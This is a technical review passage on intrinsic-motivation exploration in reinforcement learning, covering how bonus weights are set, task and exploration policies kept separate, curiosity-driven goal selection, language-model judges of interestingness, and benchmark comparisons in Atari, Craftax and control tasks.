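Whitney, Bloesch and colleagues (2021) demonstrated the bias in *Decoupled Exploration and Exploitation Policies for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, using a 40-by-40 grid with one goal. They gave each agent 20 episodes of data from a skilled player, enough to locate the goal. An agent without a bonus quickly learned the best route. An agent with a count-like bonus had the same data but kept exploring and performed worse. They point out that this is hard to avoid in theory, because the theoretical guarantees require bonuses that fade slowly and are larger than those used in practice.

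The changing reward can also slow exploration. If the agent updates its policy only between episodes, it may find the most novel state and stay there until the episode ends, long after the state has stopped being novel.

### Why one weight seldom suits several tasks

The right weight depends on the units of the task reward. In the example, suppose the agent assumes that B's reward is zero until it tries B. A count bonus then makes the agent try B only if the weight exceeds 0.5. If both rewards were 100 times as large, the weight would have to exceed 50.

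The right weight for the bonus also depends on what lies between the agent and the reward. In Deepsea, a grid where only one sequence of actions leads to the far corner, each step in the right direction carries a small penalty. Rezan notes that the bonus has to outweigh this penalty but not the reward at the end. In a search over five small environments, the best weight for a recency bonus ranged from 0.00001 in a static maze to 0.01 in a corridor.

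In *Decoupled Reinforcement Learning to Stabilise Intrinsically-Motivated Exploration*, Schäfer, Christianos and colleagues (2021) tried nine weights for the bonus, from 0.01 to 100. One of their two test environments was Hallway, a corridor they designed so that exploring and earning reward conflict. The agent has to walk to a goal and stay there, while unexplored cells may lie beyond it. No algorithm learned much in Hallway with very small or very large weights, and even small changes in the weight could determine whether an algorithm learned. Results were similarly sensitive to how fast the bonus faded.

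Schäfer and colleagues also object to the usual remedy of searching for a good weight and reporting the best run. The search is itself a form of exploration. It may find the weight that happens to lead the agent to the solution, and published results seldom count the experience gathered in the failed runs.

The same difficulty appears in video games. In *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022) compared PPO with and without a random network distillation bonus in 61 Atari games, using the single weight that worked best across games. They estimated a 49% probability that the agent with the bonus would beat the one without it. The bonus helped greatly in Montezuma's Revenge and hurt in James Bond. When they tuned the weight for each game, a bonus about as large as the task reward substantially improved the result in James Bond but worsened it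 in Yars' Revenge. James Bond is considered easy to explore, so they could not have chosen the right weight from a game's reputation for being easy or hard to explore.

### Separate values for exploring and for the task

An agent can avoid much of the bias by keeping two tables. Szita and Lőrincz described a version in 2008 in which the agent learns task values and exploration values separately and takes the action with the highest

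Q_task(s,a) + κ Q_explore(s,a)

A change in κ then takes effect immediately, whereas in a single table the old bonuses would remain in the estimates. Setting κ to zero switches exploration off. The task values can also converge even if the exploration values keep changing.

In their algorithm, however, both tables predict future returns for an agent that keeps choosing actions by the sum. The task table therefore estimates the task reward the agent will collect while exploring, which may be less than it could collect by concentrating on the task. To learn the best task behaviour, the agent has to update each table using the next-state action with the highest value in that table. Q_task then follows the ordinary Q-learning rule, and Q_explore follows the same rule with the weighted bonus in place of the task reward.

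The agent acts on Q_explore while it gathers data and on Q_task when task performance matters. It can learn Q_task from the exploration data because Q-learning does not require the agent to take the action that the update assumes. In the two-action example, Q_task approaches 0.5 for A and 0.4 for B, however often the bonus makes the agent choose B.

To test whether separate values are enough by themselves, Whitney and colleagues trained one policy to maximise the sum of two separately learned values. It never outperformed the ordinary mixture, so the benefit seems to require a separate policy for the task.

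Separating the bonus from the task reward improves the agent's final policy, but it does not recover the reward the agent gives up while exploring. An agent whose reward during learning matters would therefore still face the loss Sutton found in a static maze.

### Rezan's test with Dyna-Q+

Neural networks introduce their own errors, which makes it hard to tell how much separation contributes. Rezan therefore tested separation with tabular agents, in the bachelor's thesis that also compared two versions of Dyna-Q+. Two new agents learned task values from task reward alone and chose actions using a second table of exploration values. These exploration values contained only the recency bonus in one agent, and the bonus plus the task reward in the other. All agents used the same bonus weight within each environment, and Rezan averaged the results over 100 runs.

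| Environment | κ | Dyna-Q+ | Separate, bonus only | Separate, bonus and task reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static maze | 0.00001 | good | slightly better | slightly better |
| Blocking maze | 0.0008 | slower at first, fastest after the change | slower after the change | slowest of the three after the change |
| Shortcut maze | 0.0008 | found the shortcut after a temporary drop | found it without a drop | found it without a drop |
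| Deepsea, 8 to 30 rows | 0.008 | declined above about 15 rows | failed at 30 rows | best possible result at every size |
| Hallway, goal 10 cells away | 0.01 | settled on a suboptimal policy | learned the best policy | stuck in a loop for a long time |

Mixing the task reward with the bonus helps in Deepsea but hurts in Hallway. In a large Deepsea grid, an agent that explores only for the bonus may reach the goal once and not return for a long time, so its task values have to spread by planning alone. An agent that also pursues the task reward goes back to the goal and learns faster. In Hallway, the agent with the mixed reward learned that stepping onto the goal gave a reward of 1, and it kept stepping off and on again instead of trying to stay. The bonus for the neglected action eventually grew large enough to break the loop. Rezan acknowledges that the loop was an unintended result of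 simplifying the environment for agents without memory.

The blocking maze is the clearest exception to the thesis's conclusion that separation consistently helps. After the short path closed, the separated agents' task values still favoured it. Rezan's model relied on outcome counts, which adapt slowly. Of the separated agents, the one that had explored partly for task reward had used that path more often and took longest to recover. Dyna-Q+ recovered sooner, perhaps because its bonuses helped raise the values of other routes above the outdated ones. A model that stores only the latest outcome, like Sutton's, might have removed this disadvantage.

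Rezan also tested five bonus weights from 0.00001 to 0.005 and concluded that separation makes the agent less sensitive to the weight. That range excludes the weights that the main experiments used in Deepsea and Hallway, the two environments where the task reward is most misleading. The study is careful but small, and its rankings need further testing before they can be expected to hold in large environments.

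### Separation in neural agents

Schäfer and colleagues trained an exploration policy on the task reward plus a bonus, and a second policy on the task reward alone, using the same experience. Agents with these two policies were generally less sensitive to the bonus weight. In some of the harder tasks, they reached high scores in up to 40% fewer episodes than the best ordinary agents.

The averages over five runs were uneven, though. In Deepsea with 24 rows, PPO with a count bonus scored 0.63 when separated and 0.17 when not. With 20 rows, it scored about zero when separated and 0.46 when not. A separated Q-learning agent did best overall in Deepsea but failed in Hallway.

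Schäfer and colleagues attribute much of this instability to the task policy learning from data it did not generate. Methods such as PPO are designed for fresh data from the policy in training, so the researchers corrected for the mismatch by weighting each action by

w = π_task(a|s) / π_explore(a|s)

where π is the probability that a policy takes the action. If the task policy would take an action 90% of the time and the exploration policy takes it 1% of the time, a single example counts 90 times. One unusual outcome can then distort the whole update. Some of the drops in performance coincided with unstable weights of this kind. Q-learning needs no such correction, but a neural network can still overestimate actions that rarely appear in its data, and the maximum in the update selects those overestimates.

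The mismatch grows if the exploration policy ignores the task. In a trial with three runs, training this policy on the bonus alone still produced a successful task policy in Deepsea with 10 rows but harmed learning in a longer Hallway. In a large environment, such a policy may rarely visit the region relevant to the task. If it spreads its time evenly over 10,000 squares and the task depends on 20 of them, only 0.2% of the data are directly relevant.

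A penalty for differences between the two policies made the results of Schäfer and colleagues more stable, but it can also hold back exploration. Chen and colleagues adapted this approach to Atari and looked at the games where random network distillation beats plain PPO. Relative to PPO's score, the agent with the penalty averaged 1.5, while ordinary random network distillation averaged 385. A few games with enormous gains dominate the second average, but the penalty evidently prevented most of those gains.

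Whitney and colleagues keep the explorer near the task in another way. Their method, DEEP, trains one policy on task reward and another on the bonus, then chooses actions with probability proportional to the product

π_task(a|s) × π_explore(a|s)

Suppose the task policy gives two actions probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the exploration policy gives them 0.1 and 0.9. Multiplying the two policies gives 0.08 and 0.18, so after normalization the agent takes the second action 69% of the time. An action that the task policy almost rules out remains unlikely even if it is very novel.

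DEEP was tested on four simulated control tasks and on harder versions with sparse rewards and a narrower range of starting positions. Adding a bonus to the reward made a standard algorithm clearly worse on two of the original tasks and no better on the other two. The bonus helped on two of the harder versions and hurt on the other two. DEEP matched or slightly exceeded the standard algorithm on the original tasks and learned much faster on the harder ones. Some of this gain may come from other changes, since DEEP also recalculates old bonuses, updates its exploration policy more often and treats untried actions optimistically.

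In one test, however, Whitney and colleagues placed a tiny goal close to the start of a corridor, and random actions found it sooner than DEEP's directed exploration, which moved on to cover the rest of the corridor.

A world model can also reduce the mismatch, because the task policy can practise its own actions in imagination. Keller and colleagues use this to train a new actor and critic on a curious agent's experience before collecting any data for the task. The task policy may still choose actions the explorer rarely tried, where the model is least reliable.

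### Setting the weight automatically

The simplest automatic rule lowers the bonus weight on a fixed schedule, on the assumption that the agent should explore early and stop later. That assumption is often right. More elaborate methods adjust the weight based on the agent's results.

The method of Chen and colleagues, EIPO, maximises the sum of task reward and bonus on the condition that the agent sacrifices no task reward. Nobody knows the best achievable task reward, so EIPO trains a second policy on task reward alone and uses it as the standard. The mixed policy learns from

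(1 + μ) r + b

where μ is an adjustable weight. If the mixed policy earns less task reward than the task-only policy, μ rises and the bonus matters less. If it earns more, exploration is paying off and μ falls. With an adjustment rate of 0.01 and scores of 80 and 100, μ would rise by 0.2.

In the 61 Atari games, EIPO had a 65% probability of beating PPO without a bonus and a 59% probability of beating a bonus that faded on a schedule. The fixed weight had a 49% probability of beating PPO without a bonus. The weight μ rose during training in most games, but in Carnival it fell near the end and the score jumped. EIPO also outperformed fixed weights tuned individually for several games, which suggests that the best weight changes during training. Its advantage was less consistent with a different prediction-error bonus, so the method may need retuning for each kind of bonus.

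Comparing task rewards can also end exploration too early. In *MaxInfoRL*, Sukhija, Coros and colleagues (2024) tested several methods on control tasks where large movements reduce the reward, so an agent may learn to stand still. EIPO quickly reduced its bonus weight to zero. A plausible reason is that early attempts to move earn less reward than standing still, so exploration appears to hurt performance until an attempt succeeds.

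MaxInfoRL sets a minimum for exploration instead. Its bonus is an upper bound on information gain, calculated from the disagreement of an ensemble:

I(s,a) = Σ log(1 + σⱼ² / σ²)

Here σⱼ² is the ensemble's variance for the j-th predicted quantity and σ² is the noise variance. If the two are equal, that quantity contributes 0.69, and if the ensemble's variance is a hundredth of the noise variance, it contributes 0.01. No fixed minimum for the expected information gain would suit every task, so MaxInfoRL uses the expected gain of a slowly updated copy of the current policy as the minimum. The weight on the bonus rises when the current policy's expected gain is below the copy's. The minimum falls automatically as the models improve.

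Over five runs per task, MaxInfoRL matched or beat the baselines on almost every control problem, including those that penalize movement. It was slightly slower at teaching a simulated humanoid to stand, which needs little exploration. MaxInfoRL has to train an ensemble just to calculate the bonus, but a model-based agent may already have one. *SOMBRL* (2025) applies the weighted sum to such agents and proves regret bounds for continuous states and actions. Mixing can therefore be sound if the bonus measures epistemic uncertainty and has a suitable weight.

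*Agent57* trains 32 policies, each with its own fixed bonus weight and discount factor, and a separate learner selects the ones that have recently earned the most task reward. The learner can return to policies with larger bonus weights later in training, but it has no basis for choosing until some policy finds a task reward. *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that the best balance between bonus and task reward may differ between states, which a single weight per policy cannot express.

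### Taking the bonus back, or leaving it out

*Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) still adds the bonus to the task reward, but first converts it into a form that provably leaves the best policies unchanged. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) explains that, at the last step of an episode, the method in effect subtracts all the bonuses the agent has received. An agent that earned bonuses of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 would lose 0.6 at the end, with an adjustment for discounting. In two small grid environments, the method prevented the agent from settling on a suboptimal policy and could speed up training.

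The guarantee is less useful for an agent that plans well. A learner that works backwards slowly from experience is influenced by the early bonuses before it accounts for the later deductions that cancel them. A planner that looks ahead to the end of the episode accounts for both from the start, so the bonuses give it no reason to explore.

Two methods from 2026 avoid adding the bonus to the task reward. *Intrinsic Reward Policy Optimization for Sparse-Reward Environments* (2026) trains several exploratory policies, each on its own intrinsic reward, and uses the amount of task reward each one finds to update a base policy that is optimised only for the task. *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (2026) goes further and explores by tree search guided by uncertainty, without training any policy to maximise a bonus. This avoids having to unlearn inflated policy values when a region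 stops being new, but the search still needs a measure of uncertainty that leads it to the right places.

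## Choosing which novelty is worth seeking

An agent in a large environment cannot visit every new state, so even with a perfect measure of novelty it still needs a way to choose among them. Suppose an agent has a million steps in a world with a billion equally novel states, of which 1,000 matter for some task. If it never visits a state twice, it sees 0.1% of the world and, on average, one of the states that matter.

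*SENSEI* (Sancaktar, Gumbsch and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a robot at a desk. The robot could move its arm through all the empty space above the desk, or hit the desk at many different speeds, and each attempt would be new. A person would go straight for the drawer and the objects, since most tasks at a desk involve them. The robot starts without this knowledge and finds out which actions have interesting consequences only by trying them.

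### Pursuing one missing piece of information

Ady and colleagues propose that machines should have what psychologists call specific curiosity, the desire for a particular piece of information. Their running example is the reader of a mystery novel who wonders how some dark fluid came to be on a wall. The reader doesn't know the answer but knows enough about fluids and walls to recognise it, and can plan how to get it by reading on or by asking someone who has finished the book. From research on people and animals, they derive five properties that a curious machine should have:

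- Directedness: the agent plans a course of action towards the information it lacks.
- Cessation when satisfied: its interest in a question ends as soon as it has the answer.
- Voluntary exposure: it learns to seek out situations that raise new questions, as a reader returns to a good bookshop.
- Transience: its curiosity also ends when something else takes its attention, so it doesn't search forever for an answer it cannot find.
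- Coherent long-term learning: its questions build on what it already knows.

The agent's choice of which novelty to seek depends mostly on coherent long-term learning. The other properties keep the agent from wasting effort on a question it already has, but they give it little reason to prefer one question to another.

Ady and colleagues object that exploration bonuses rely on states repeating. A bonus attaches to a state of the environment, and the agent learns to return to that state. But once the agent has learned something, it does not return to its earlier state of knowledge. The answer to a question is also usually somewhere other than where the question arose. Rereading a page that mentions a stain on the wall does not explain the stain, yet a bonus for that surprising page would send the agent back to it until the bonus faded. Repetition is sometimes right, for example when someone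 steps on a floorboard several times to check whether it creaks. The number of repetitions should then depend on the question, but a count bonus fades at the same rate everywhere.

The objection applies most strongly to reactive bonuses. Information gain already measures a change in the agent's beliefs, and an agent such as MAX can plan towards it. But under information gain, a bit of information about the speed of a useless collision counts as much as a bit about the contents of the drawer.

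### A bookshop in a grid

Ady and colleagues built a small agent with the first three properties. It moves through an 11-by-11 grid and can go up, diagonally up or sideways, or stay still. When it leaves the top of the grid, it reappears in the middle of the bottom row. The central square represents the bookshop. Each time the agent enters it, the program picks one of nine squares near the top as the target, which represents the answer to a question. The grid offers no task reward.

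While the agent has a target, it follows a temporary table of values C(s), which it calculates with a perfect model of the grid. Every step short of the target costs 1, so C is more negative the further away the target is. When the agent arrives, the program deletes the target and resets C to zero. The rest of the time, the agent follows a lasting table V and takes a random action 20% of the time. After every step, it updates the lasting table:

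V(s) ← V(s) + α [ r + γ V(s′) − V(s) − C(s) ]

C is negative, so subtracting it raises the value of each square the agent crosses on its way to a target. With α = 0.01, a square where C is −3 gains 0.03 if the other terms are zero. The gain is largest where the search begins and is zero where it ends.

Over 30 runs of 5,000 steps, the central square acquired the highest lasting value, while the values of the target squares stayed close to zero. The agent learned to go straight to the source of new targets, but not to revisit old ones. This learned preference for the central square is more informative than directedness and cessation, because those follow directly from how the program works.

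Removing any one property disrupted the cycle. Without directedness, the agent reached an average of 1.2 targets per run, and none in nearly half of the runs. Without voluntary exposure, it reached 54.2, still far fewer than the complete agent. Without cessation, it stayed at its first target for 4,996 further visits.

When the grid was 101 squares wide or tall, the agent still came to value the central square most, but it had a new problem. Every square it crosses while it has a target gains some value, and these squares can hold it back later. In one run on a wide grid where the agent no longer returned to the bottom middle, it visited the source of targets only twice in 5,000 steps.

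The experiment shows that the properties can work together, but it does not test whether an agent can choose its questions well. The program set when a question arose and where its answer was, and gave the agent an exact map. Ady and colleagues describe these as deliberate simplifications of unsolved problems. They report no comparison with exploration bonuses, which serve a different purpose and would not have helped in this grid.

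### Planning which goal to explore from

An agent can partly direct itself by setting its own goals. Latyshev and Panov treat this as a separate use of a world model, alongside adding a bonus to the reward and training an exploration policy. Many such agents choose states they have rarely visited as goals. However, an agent may not yet be able to reach such a state, or may reach it and find a dead end.

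Hu, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *Planning Goals for Exploration*, score a goal by what the agent could discover after trying to reach it. Their method, PEG, has the usual two policies, one for reaching goals and one for exploring. At the start of each episode, the agent does the following:

1. It generates a set of candidate goals.
2. For each candidate, it simulates in its world model how its current goal-reaching policy would behave.
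3. It estimates how much ensemble disagreement the exploration policy would find if it took over where the simulated attempt ends. This estimate is the goal's score.
4. It concentrates the search on the best candidates, picks a goal, and pursues it in the real environment for the first half of the episode. It spends the second half exploring.

If s_T is the state in which the attempt ends and V_explore is the expected discounted sum of disagreement from there, the score is

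score(g) = E[ V_explore(s_T) ]

Suppose a remote room has an exploration value of 10, but the agent would reach it only 10% of the time and would otherwise end up somewhere worth 1. The remote room's score is 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9. A nearer room worth 4, which the agent would reach 90% of the time, scores 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 1 = 3.7, so the agent heads there. As the agent becomes more skilled, it would reach the remote room more often, so that room's score rises without any change to the rule.

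The goal does not have to be novel or even reachable. In a maze with a simulated four-legged robot, PEG sometimes set goals inside a wall, because trying to reach them took the robot to a good place to start exploring. PEG stopped setting these goals as the world model and the policy improved.

Hu and colleagues compared PEG with four other methods in four simulated environments, with ten runs each. Halfway through training in the robot's maze, PEG had visited the furthest part about 68,000 times, compared with about 3,000 for the closest competitor, which chose rarely visited states as goals. On the hardest task, stacking three blocks with a robot arm, PEG succeeded about 30% of the time and the other methods almost never did.

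Badly chosen goals can be worse than having no goals. In a task with a walking robot, an agent that explored only by following model disagreement did better than two agents that first went to a goal and then used the same exploration policy. PEG never succeeded in the maze unless it also explored after attempting to reach its goal.

PEG avoids novelty that the agent cannot reach and places that lead to nothing new, but it does not favor a new stack of blocks over a new way of scattering them. Hu and colleagues expect purely unsupervised methods to fail within a reasonable time when the range of possible goals is extremely large, and they suggest that the agent may then need information about its likely tasks. *Learning World Models for Unconstrained Goal Navigation* describes a variant that supplies some of this information by mixing PEG's goals with goals from the environment.

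### Borrowing a sense of what is interesting

Pretrained language models are one possible source of such information. *OMNI* (2023) is based on the idea that these models have learned human notions of what is interesting from their training text. It uses a model to pick tasks that are interesting as well as learnable, since an agent could otherwise practise endless variations of one trivial task. Its successor, *OMNI-EPIC* (2024), generates new tasks and the code for their environments. A model then compares each new task with the most similar ones in an archive and judges whether it is new in an interesting way.

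Two other earlier methods guide an agent within a single environment. As Sancaktar and colleagues describe them, ELLM (2023) uses a language model to suggest meaningful goals based on a text description of the agent's state, while Motif (2023) uses one to compare captions of events in the dungeon game NetHack and turns the comparisons into a reward. Both need text descriptions, which a robot's camera does not provide.

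SENSEI, the method of Sancaktar and colleagues, works from images and trains a world model. The agent first gathers experience with Plan2Explore, which seeks ensemble disagreement. GPT-4 then looks at pairs of images from this experience and answers which is more interesting. A small network learns to give each image a score that agrees with these answers. In the usual form of this technique, the predicted chance that the judge prefers image 1 to image 2 is

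P = 1 / (1 + e^(R₂ − R₁))

where R₁ and R₂ are the two scores. A difference of 1 corresponds to a 73% preference. GPT-4 is no longer needed after that. For the dungeon tasks, 100,000 comparisons at $0.002 each cost about $200.

When the agent explores again, its world model learns to predict the scores, so the agent can judge imagined states as well as real ones. It trains its exploration policy on the reward

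a × interestingness + d × disagreement

The weights a and d depend on where the agent is. In the robot environment, a is 1 and d is 0 until the predicted interestingness reaches the top quarter of its recent range. Then a falls to 0.1 and d rises to 1. The agent therefore first heads for something interesting and then tries actions whose results it cannot yet predict. None of the six fixed settings tested did better than switching the weights this way.

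Sancaktar and colleagues tested SENSEI on two MiniHack dungeon tasks, with ten runs each. The agent had to find a key and use it to open either a door or a chest. Without any reward for these tasks, SENSEI picked up the key, opened the door and found the chest more often than Plan2Explore did. On a simulated desk, averaged over three runs, SENSEI interacted with most of the objects more than Plan2Explore, which mostly stretched the robot's arm.

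Disagreement was also necessary. An agent that followed only the interestingness score carried the key to the chest and stayed there, because standing at the chest with the key scored highly and opening it would have ended the episode. The score does not fall with repetition, so something else has to make the agent move on. The agent in the grid experiment failed in much the same way when Ady's team removed cessation. Motif addresses this problem by reducing the reward for events that have already occurred often in the episode.

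The experience also made the world model more useful. A DreamerV3 agent that started with SENSEI's model learned both dungeon tasks faster than one that started with Plan2Explore's model or from scratch. In the task with the door, PPO needed more than 20 million steps to succeed consistently. Sancaktar and colleagues say this is roughly 100 times as many as SENSEI needed, but that figure cannot include SENSEI's million steps of exploration beforehand. With those steps included, PPO needed about 17 times as many.

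### Errors in the borrowed judgement

A pretrained judge can be wrong about what an image shows. GPT-4 sometimes mistook the entrance staircase in the dungeon for the exit, so the researchers changed the graphics. In the desk environment, it judged 200,000 pairs of images from two camera angles, and its answers for the two angles agreed only 70% of the time. Sancaktar and colleagues kept only the pairs on which the answers agreed. When they replaced GPT-4 with a hand-written rule for what counts as interesting, the agent interacted with objects more often, so errors in GPT-4's judgements had reduced the potential benefit.

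The judge ranks only what the first agent to explore has found, so it can also reinforce that agent's habits. With the hand-written rule and Plan2Explore's data, SENSEI focused on the sliding cabinet and an upright block, which the arm tends to hit when it stretches out. With richer data from another explorer, it focused on the ball, the drawer and a flat block. The researchers suggest repeating the process, so that each round of exploration gives the judge better images to rank.

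A more basic objection is that useful discoveries may look dull to people. In the desk experiment, the prompt to GPT-4 described an arm stretched out without touching anything as a sign of an uninteresting image, yet Plan2Explore opened the sliding cabinet fully many times just by stretching its arm. The experiment did not include tasks designed to reward behaviour that people would overlook, so it does not measure how much such a prior might reduce performance.

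The main measure of success, interactions with objects, also closely matched what the prompt had described as interesting. When GPT-4 wrote its own description of the environment, the agent interacted with the objects about as often, so the result is less likely to have depended on the prompt's wording. Human judgement still played a part, because the researchers had used their hand-written rule to preselect pairs of images for GPT-4.

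*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models share human notions of interestingness. It compared five models with 175 people in a game about brewing potions. On each of 144 turns, the player chose one of six potions and then guessed its recipe. Knowing some recipes helped with others, and a surprise test at the end covered all six. A player who kept brewing one familiar potion would have a perfect record during the game but know only one of the six recipes.

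People explored the potions gradually and in widely different ways. Most of the models either kept using one solution or performed surprisingly poorly, and repeated runs of the same model varied little. Asking the models to reason step by step, or to act as the students in the original study, helped only somewhat. The models included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Testing the later GPT-5.4 on the same online version that people played led to the same conclusions.

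These results are a reason to doubt any method that relies on a language model to choose a varied series of goals. They count less against SENSEI, which uses a model only to compare images and gets variety from disagreement. They also measure how closely a model's choices resemble people's, and an agent could in principle explore well by choosing goals that people would not.

### Language models as explorers

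Researchers now also apply these ideas to agents built on language models. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, warns that a language model can raise some novelty scores just by writing incoherent text, much as a curious agent in a maze can earn bonuses from unpredictable images on a television.

In *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026) argue that current language-model agents mostly vary their outputs at random. In their view, a curious agent must predict how its environment will respond, improve those predictions from what it observes, choose actions it expects to improve them, and retain what it has learned. An agent studying a new material, for example, would keep several competing hypotheses and run the experiment whose outcome best distinguishes them. This closely resembles specific curiosity. For open-ended settings, they also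 require the agent to choose for itself what to investigate. The paper reports no experiments and leaves open whether a model could meet some of these requirements through in-context learning.

*What You Think is What You See* (2026) comes closer to such an agent. Its method, GLANCE, combines curiosity with world modelling in a vision-language model, so the agent looks for observations that could prove its current beliefs wrong.

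A vision-language model can also direct the exploration of a separate robot policy. In *Prompt Driven Exploration* (2026), the model examines where the robot fails and rewrites its instructions. A new instruction can change the robot's whole approach, whereas random noise in its movements mostly produces small variations on the same attempt. The robot could learn even tasks at which it initially never succeeded.

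*Look Before You Leap* (2026) instead trains a language-model agent to explore by rewarding it for the share of important states, objects and possible actions it discovers in an environment. Trained agents did better both when they went straight to a task and when they explored first, while exploring without this training could make performance worse. The reward depends on a list of what is worth finding in each training environment, so the agent has to apply what it learns about exploring to environments without such a list.

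## Evidence from complex environments

An exploration bonus is worth using only if the agent does better with it than without it, after allowing for the experience and computation that exploring takes. Many papers make this hard to judge because they change the learning algorithm along with the bonus, or test only on games known to need exploration. Comparisons that change only the bonus are more informative.

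### Twenty-four intrinsic rewards in one agent

Keller and colleagues made a similar comparison for agents with world models, sorting 24 intrinsic rewards into three families. Nine are curiosity rewards, which measure prediction error, model uncertainty or learning progress. Four are entropy rewards, which favour parts of the state space the agent has rarely visited. Eleven are competency rewards, which favour control over the environment, for example by rewarding skills whose results the agent can tell apart.

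The researchers used each reward to train an exploration policy within the same Dreamer design. They trained a separate task policy inside the world model on predicted task rewards, which did not affect exploration or how the world model represented observations. They then tested the task policy before it had gathered any experience of its own, comparing it with an agent trained on the task from the start and an agent whose data came from random actions.

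The first test used 25 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard set of simulated bodies that an agent must balance, swing or move. The agents received joint positions and similar measurements instead of images, and explored for a million steps. Many of the intrinsic rewards produced task policies as good as the task-trained agent's. Ensemble disagreement, *Never Give Up* and a more elaborate estimate of information gain called CIG came close to the best score.

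Craftax Classic was much harder. It is a fast version of Crafter, a survival game in which the player gathers materials and makes tools. The player earns rewards for achievements, many of which depend on earlier ones. For example, mining stone requires a wooden pickaxe. After five million steps of exploration from images, the best method reached 51% of the task-trained agent's score. Many of the entropy and competency rewards beat random actions on the control tasks but not here. Plain prediction error, measured on the world model's compact representation, did especially well.

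Keller and colleagues suspect that competency rewards do poorly because they require estimating statistical relationships between skills and complicated observations. They attribute the general drop to the structure of the game, since curiosity still worked well when a simulated walker had to learn from images. That is plausible, but the two tests also differed in network size and type of action. The agent's replay buffer also held only 500,000 entries, about a tenth of the experience gathered in Craftax, so much of what the agent discovered early on could have disappeared from the data by the end of pretraining.

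In a simulated kitchen, too, a bonus could prepare an agent well for one task but not another. After a million steps, the agent with random network distillation had a model good enough to complete the microwave task every time. None of the bonuses led to success with the hinged cabinet. Only one led to any success with the bottom burner, and it did so in 20% of attempts.

### How much task experience the exploration saves

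A pretrained world model can still be useful when its first task policy is poor. To measure this, Keller and colleagues kept the model and the stored experience, started a new task policy from scratch, and let it practise in the real environment. After 500,000 steps in Craftax, the agent pretrained with *Never Give Up* scored 15.8, while an agent without pretraining scored 5.9. The agent without pretraining needed about 3.11 million steps, 6.2 times as many, to reach 15.8.

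That ratio leaves out the five million steps of exploration. With those included, the pretrained agent used 5.5 million steps, 1.8 times as many as the agent that trained only on the task. Pretraining would reduce the total if the same model served several tasks and saved as many steps on each. Two tasks would take 6 million steps with pretraining and 6.2 million without it. For a single task, the exploration is worthwhile only if steps without a task reward are much easier to collect, for example because nobody has to supervise them.

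The paper also compares simple intrinsic rewards with more elaborate versions of the same idea. The figures below are average gains over training from scratch, as a percentage of the task-trained agent's score. They cover nine settings: a walker with joint measurements, a walker with images, and Craftax, each with three ways of training the world model's code.

| Idea | Simple version | More elaborate versions |
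|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 17.7% | 12.8% with inverse-dynamics features |
| Information gain | 19.8% for ensemble disagreement | 18.0% for MAX, 10.7% for CIG |
| Novelty over the agent's lifetime | 20.1% for random network distillation | 23.8% for *Never Give Up*, which adds an episodic bonus |
| Distance from previously visited states | −1.7% for a variant of a method called APT | 25.8% for Proto-RL, which learns its features differently |

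Surprisingly, CIG gained less on average than MAX, even though CIG, unlike MAX, accounts for what the earlier steps on an imagined path would already have revealed. This extra complexity may not be the cause, because the methods also used different predictors and settings. The APT variant differs from the published method, so its low score is not evidence against the original.

Curiosity methods were the strongest family overall, but Proto-RL, an entropy method, had the highest average in the table. For the walker with joint measurements, the best reward depended on whether the measure was the final score or the amount of experience saved. A designer therefore cannot pick one intrinsic reward from this study and expect it to be best elsewhere.

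Keller and colleagues suggest that *Never Give Up* does well in Craftax because its two time scales of novelty supplement the world model's memory. Their implementation makes this explanation uncertain. In imagination, the episodic bonus compares a state only with earlier states in the same 15-step trajectory. That may discourage the agent from wandering back and forth, but it can hardly provide information about what the agent did several hundred steps ago.

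### When more imagined training hurts

More training inside the model did not always help. In an image-based walker task, it improved both the first task policy and that policy's later progress in the real environment. In Craftax, increasing this training from 5,000 to 50,000 updates improved the first policy but slowed its later learning. A policy trained for about 500,000 updates started no better and adapted much worse.

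The policy with the most practice had trained alongside the world model during exploration, while the other two were trained from scratch on the finished model. The comparison between 5,000 and 50,000 updates is therefore cleaner, and the problem already appears there. Keller and colleagues attribute it to the model's uneven accuracy. A model may represent familiar situations well and the next achievement badly, so further practice fits the policy more closely to what the model already covers. When the agent returns to the real game, it first has to unlearn some of that behavior.

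This limits the benefit of planning described for Dyna-Q+. Extra planning updates spread correct information to more states in a small table, but in a neural model of a large game they can also strengthen the agent's preference for the part it has explored over the part it still needs to explore.

### Gains on one Atari game

The main precedent for this kind of comparison used agents without world models. In *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment*, Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2021) added several bonuses to Rainbow, an improved version of neural Q-learning, and tested the resulting agents on 60 Atari games. They compared the bonuses with ε-greedy exploration and with NoisyNets, which adds learned random noise to the network's weights and gives no novelty bonus.

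The researchers tuned each bonus on Montezuma's Revenge, trained every agent for 200 million frames and averaged the scores over five runs. The first six games in the table are hard to explore and have sparse rewards, while the last three are easier.

| Game | ε-greedy | NoisyNets | Pseudo-count | Random network distillation | Inverse-dynamics prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 780 | 2,435 | 5,028 | 5,199 | 2,796 |
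| Private Eye | 26,039 | 4,340 | 5,277 | 19,422 | 26,364 |
| Gravitar | 1,999 | 1,338 | 1,442 | 1,246 | 1,333 |
| Venture | 1,592 | 1,646 | 1,356 | 1,555 | 1,556 |
| Solaris | 1,793 | 3,025 | 1,623 | 1,684 | 1,470 |
| Pitfall | −5 | −16 | −7 | −2 | −36 |
| Seaquest | 16,045 | 20,898 | 27,028 | 11,821 | 15,470 |
| Chopper Command | 12,578 | 9,556 | 12,133 | 2,675 | 11,595 |
| Asterix | 17,337 | 42,993 | 14,856 | 18,773 | 17,287 |

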